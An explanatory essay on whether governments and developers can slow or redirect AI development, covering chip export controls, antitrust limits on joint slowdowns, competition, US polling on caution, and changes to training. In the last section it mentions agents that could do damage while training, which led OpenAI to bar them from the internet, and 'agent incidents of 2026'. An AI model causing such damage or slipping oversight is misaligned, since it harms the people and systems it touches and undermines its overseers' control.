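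In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping reached a narrow understanding between the United States and China about how AI is used, agreeing that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept because neither military wanted to hand over that decision. An agreement to give up AI capabilities would be much harder, since each government would want to verify that the other was complying.

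### Few developers and fewer chipmakers

Optimists about steering often point out that a government would need to influence only a few organisations. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model, and most of them depend on accelerators that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is unusually well suited to regulation because large data centres are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, and governments can deny people access to them, none of which is true of ideas or software.

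The United States has used this advantage since October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions have probably slowed Chinese developers, but those developers are not far behind. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. More efficient methods also weaken any rule based on a fixed amount of computation. One estimate suggests that the computation needed to achieve the same result in frontier pretraining falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer would need only about a sixteenth as much after three years.

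Chip controls also mainly affect the speed of AI development rather than its direction. The same accelerators can train a model that is easy to monitor or one that isn't, so a quota slows both. To influence direction, a government would have to attach conditions, for example by licensing large data centres only for developers who meet a monitoring standard. Officials could do this without understanding every detail of a model, but they would need an effective standard.

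A few producers can agree among themselves more easily than many can, but competition law may forbid it. If rivals jointly decide to develop their products more slowly, a court could treat them as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked American legislators whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei also thinks some forms of coordination would need the government's support. A law requiring the same restraint from every company would avoid this problem, and could also bind a company that refused to join.

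A law written by the leading companies might serve them better than the public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would keep out competitors. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the charge, arguing that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI in public, and that businesses lose influence when an issue becomes politically important.

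Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, suggests that the laboratories have a simpler commercial motive for supporting pacing. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for the laboratories to show investors a profit. If he is right, their support is poor evidence that they would accept a measure that cost them money, but a government that wanted to slow AI down would also face less resistance than it might expect.

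### Rivalry and the cost of delay

The opposing argument is that restraint fails under competition, because a company or country that holds back gives its rivals the lead. A report summarised by Fudan University makes this argument against a pause by one laboratory. It proposes a pause only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stop together and each can verify that the others have stopped.

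The American government rejects a general slowdown. Trump said in late September that he would never "stifle" AI, and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The accord he signed with the companies fits this position, since auditors and board committees don't require anyone to slow down.

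Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back a product without a treaty or law, but Meta decided for itself what was dangerous and was free to release the model whenever it thought the problem was solved. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also disagrees with Amodei and Altman about slowing down. His company sells the chips for new models, so it would lose orders if developers trained fewer.

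Even people who want a slower pace accept part of this argument. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined, which would clarify how much of Amodei's objection is about rivals and how much is about lost benefits.

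Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices. When Anthropic hires someone attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the new employee to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This could work for measures that are easy to adopt and that researchers care about, such as publishing evaluations. It seems unlikely to persuade a company to give up a large lead.

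The way governments talk about the rivalry can make it harder to escape. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises also create lock-in, because governments have to justify the money they invest and deliver what they have promised.

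Delaying advanced AI has drawbacks even when a developer has no rivals. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and AI might bring forward many such cures. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would lose a million lives, or one in 8,000 of the world's population. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Many AI researchers think the risk of extinction is far higher than that. But the delay would help only if people used the time to reduce the risk. If some developers merely stopped while others continued, it might save nobody.

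The events of 2026 suggest that companies can hold back for a few weeks and stay competitive. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it remained one of the leading developers. Competition is a much stronger reason against a year-long pause by one company, which nobody has tried, than against inexpensive changes to how developers train or monitor their models. OpenAI cites the effect of its pause as a reason for common standards, and says it does not know what precautions its rivals take.

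### What the public wants

Altman thinks the public will soon have to choose how far to let AI surpass human intelligence, according to a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). US opinion polls show a clear and fairly stable preference for caution. In 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72 percent of Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021.

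In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if companies then developed AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose the rules. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI at all, or at least not until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its wording may be biased, but its results resemble Gallup's.

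These answers are better evidence of how fast people want AI to develop than of which kind of AI they want. The pollsters did not ask whether people would pay more for a model whose reasoning an overseer could read, or accept a less capable assistant in exchange for a mathematical guarantee. Few people know enough about the designs to have an opinion. The polls also cover only one country and predate the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

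What people buy is poor evidence of what they would vote for, because one customer who gives up a chatbot does almost nothing to make AI safer. About 800 million people used ChatGPT every week by October 2025, which looks less cautious than people's answers. But a person can use a product and still want stricter rules for everyone who makes it, just as American drivers in 1970 bought polluting cars while Congress prepared to ban them.

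Governments could consult the public on AI policy more directly. Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, criticises leaving AI policy to invited experts, who tend to discuss how to make advanced AI safe rather than whether to build it. She points to the consultation before the 2025 summit in Paris, which gathered more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, though mostly from Europe and America. She also notes that societies have limited research itself, as with nuclear weapons and human embryos.

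An elected government that wanted slower AI development and stricter oversight would therefore have the support of most American voters, but not a mandate for a particular design. This may not matter much in practice. Voters in 1970 had no settled view on catalytic converters either, and Congress needed only to know that they wanted cleaner air. A government could similarly set a standard for overseeing AI and let developers work out how to meet it.

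### Changes to the systems themselves

So far, the attempts have changed when models are trained and released more than how they are designed. The biggest change to a training method came after OpenAI's September pause, when the company barred agents from accessing the internet during training. The more isolated environment should limit the damage agents can do while they learn. The change, which OpenAI made in 11 days, steers training within the existing design but does not make the trained network easier to understand. OpenAI acted after its own security failed, without waiting for a law.

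Anthropic's measures also mostly change what is around the network rather than the network itself. The company has moved sensitive training to isolated clusters of computers, repaired more than 18,000 security problems and held back releases while it improves its classifiers. Its transfer of staff to alignment work might matter more in the long run, because alignment engineers are likely to try different changes to rewards and training data than capabilities engineers. Whether this leads to a different kind of model will depend on how long they stay in that work. Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

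OpenAI's limit on recurrent depth in Astra is the clearest example of a developer restraining an architecture so that people can oversee it. OpenAI set the limit itself and could relax it in the next model. The outside evaluators, the Californian reports and the European inspection powers may make such a change easier to notice, but none of the American measures described here forbids it.

No law, pause or agreement has moved a leading developer away from large trained networks, but almost none was meant to. This is only weak evidence that redirection is impossible. European regulators have had their powers for four months and New York's law has not yet taken effect, whereas American carmakers had five years to fit catalytic converters after Congress ordered cleaner cars. The attempts of 2026 show that a developer can change its training environment within weeks when it thinks the danger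 is serious enough.
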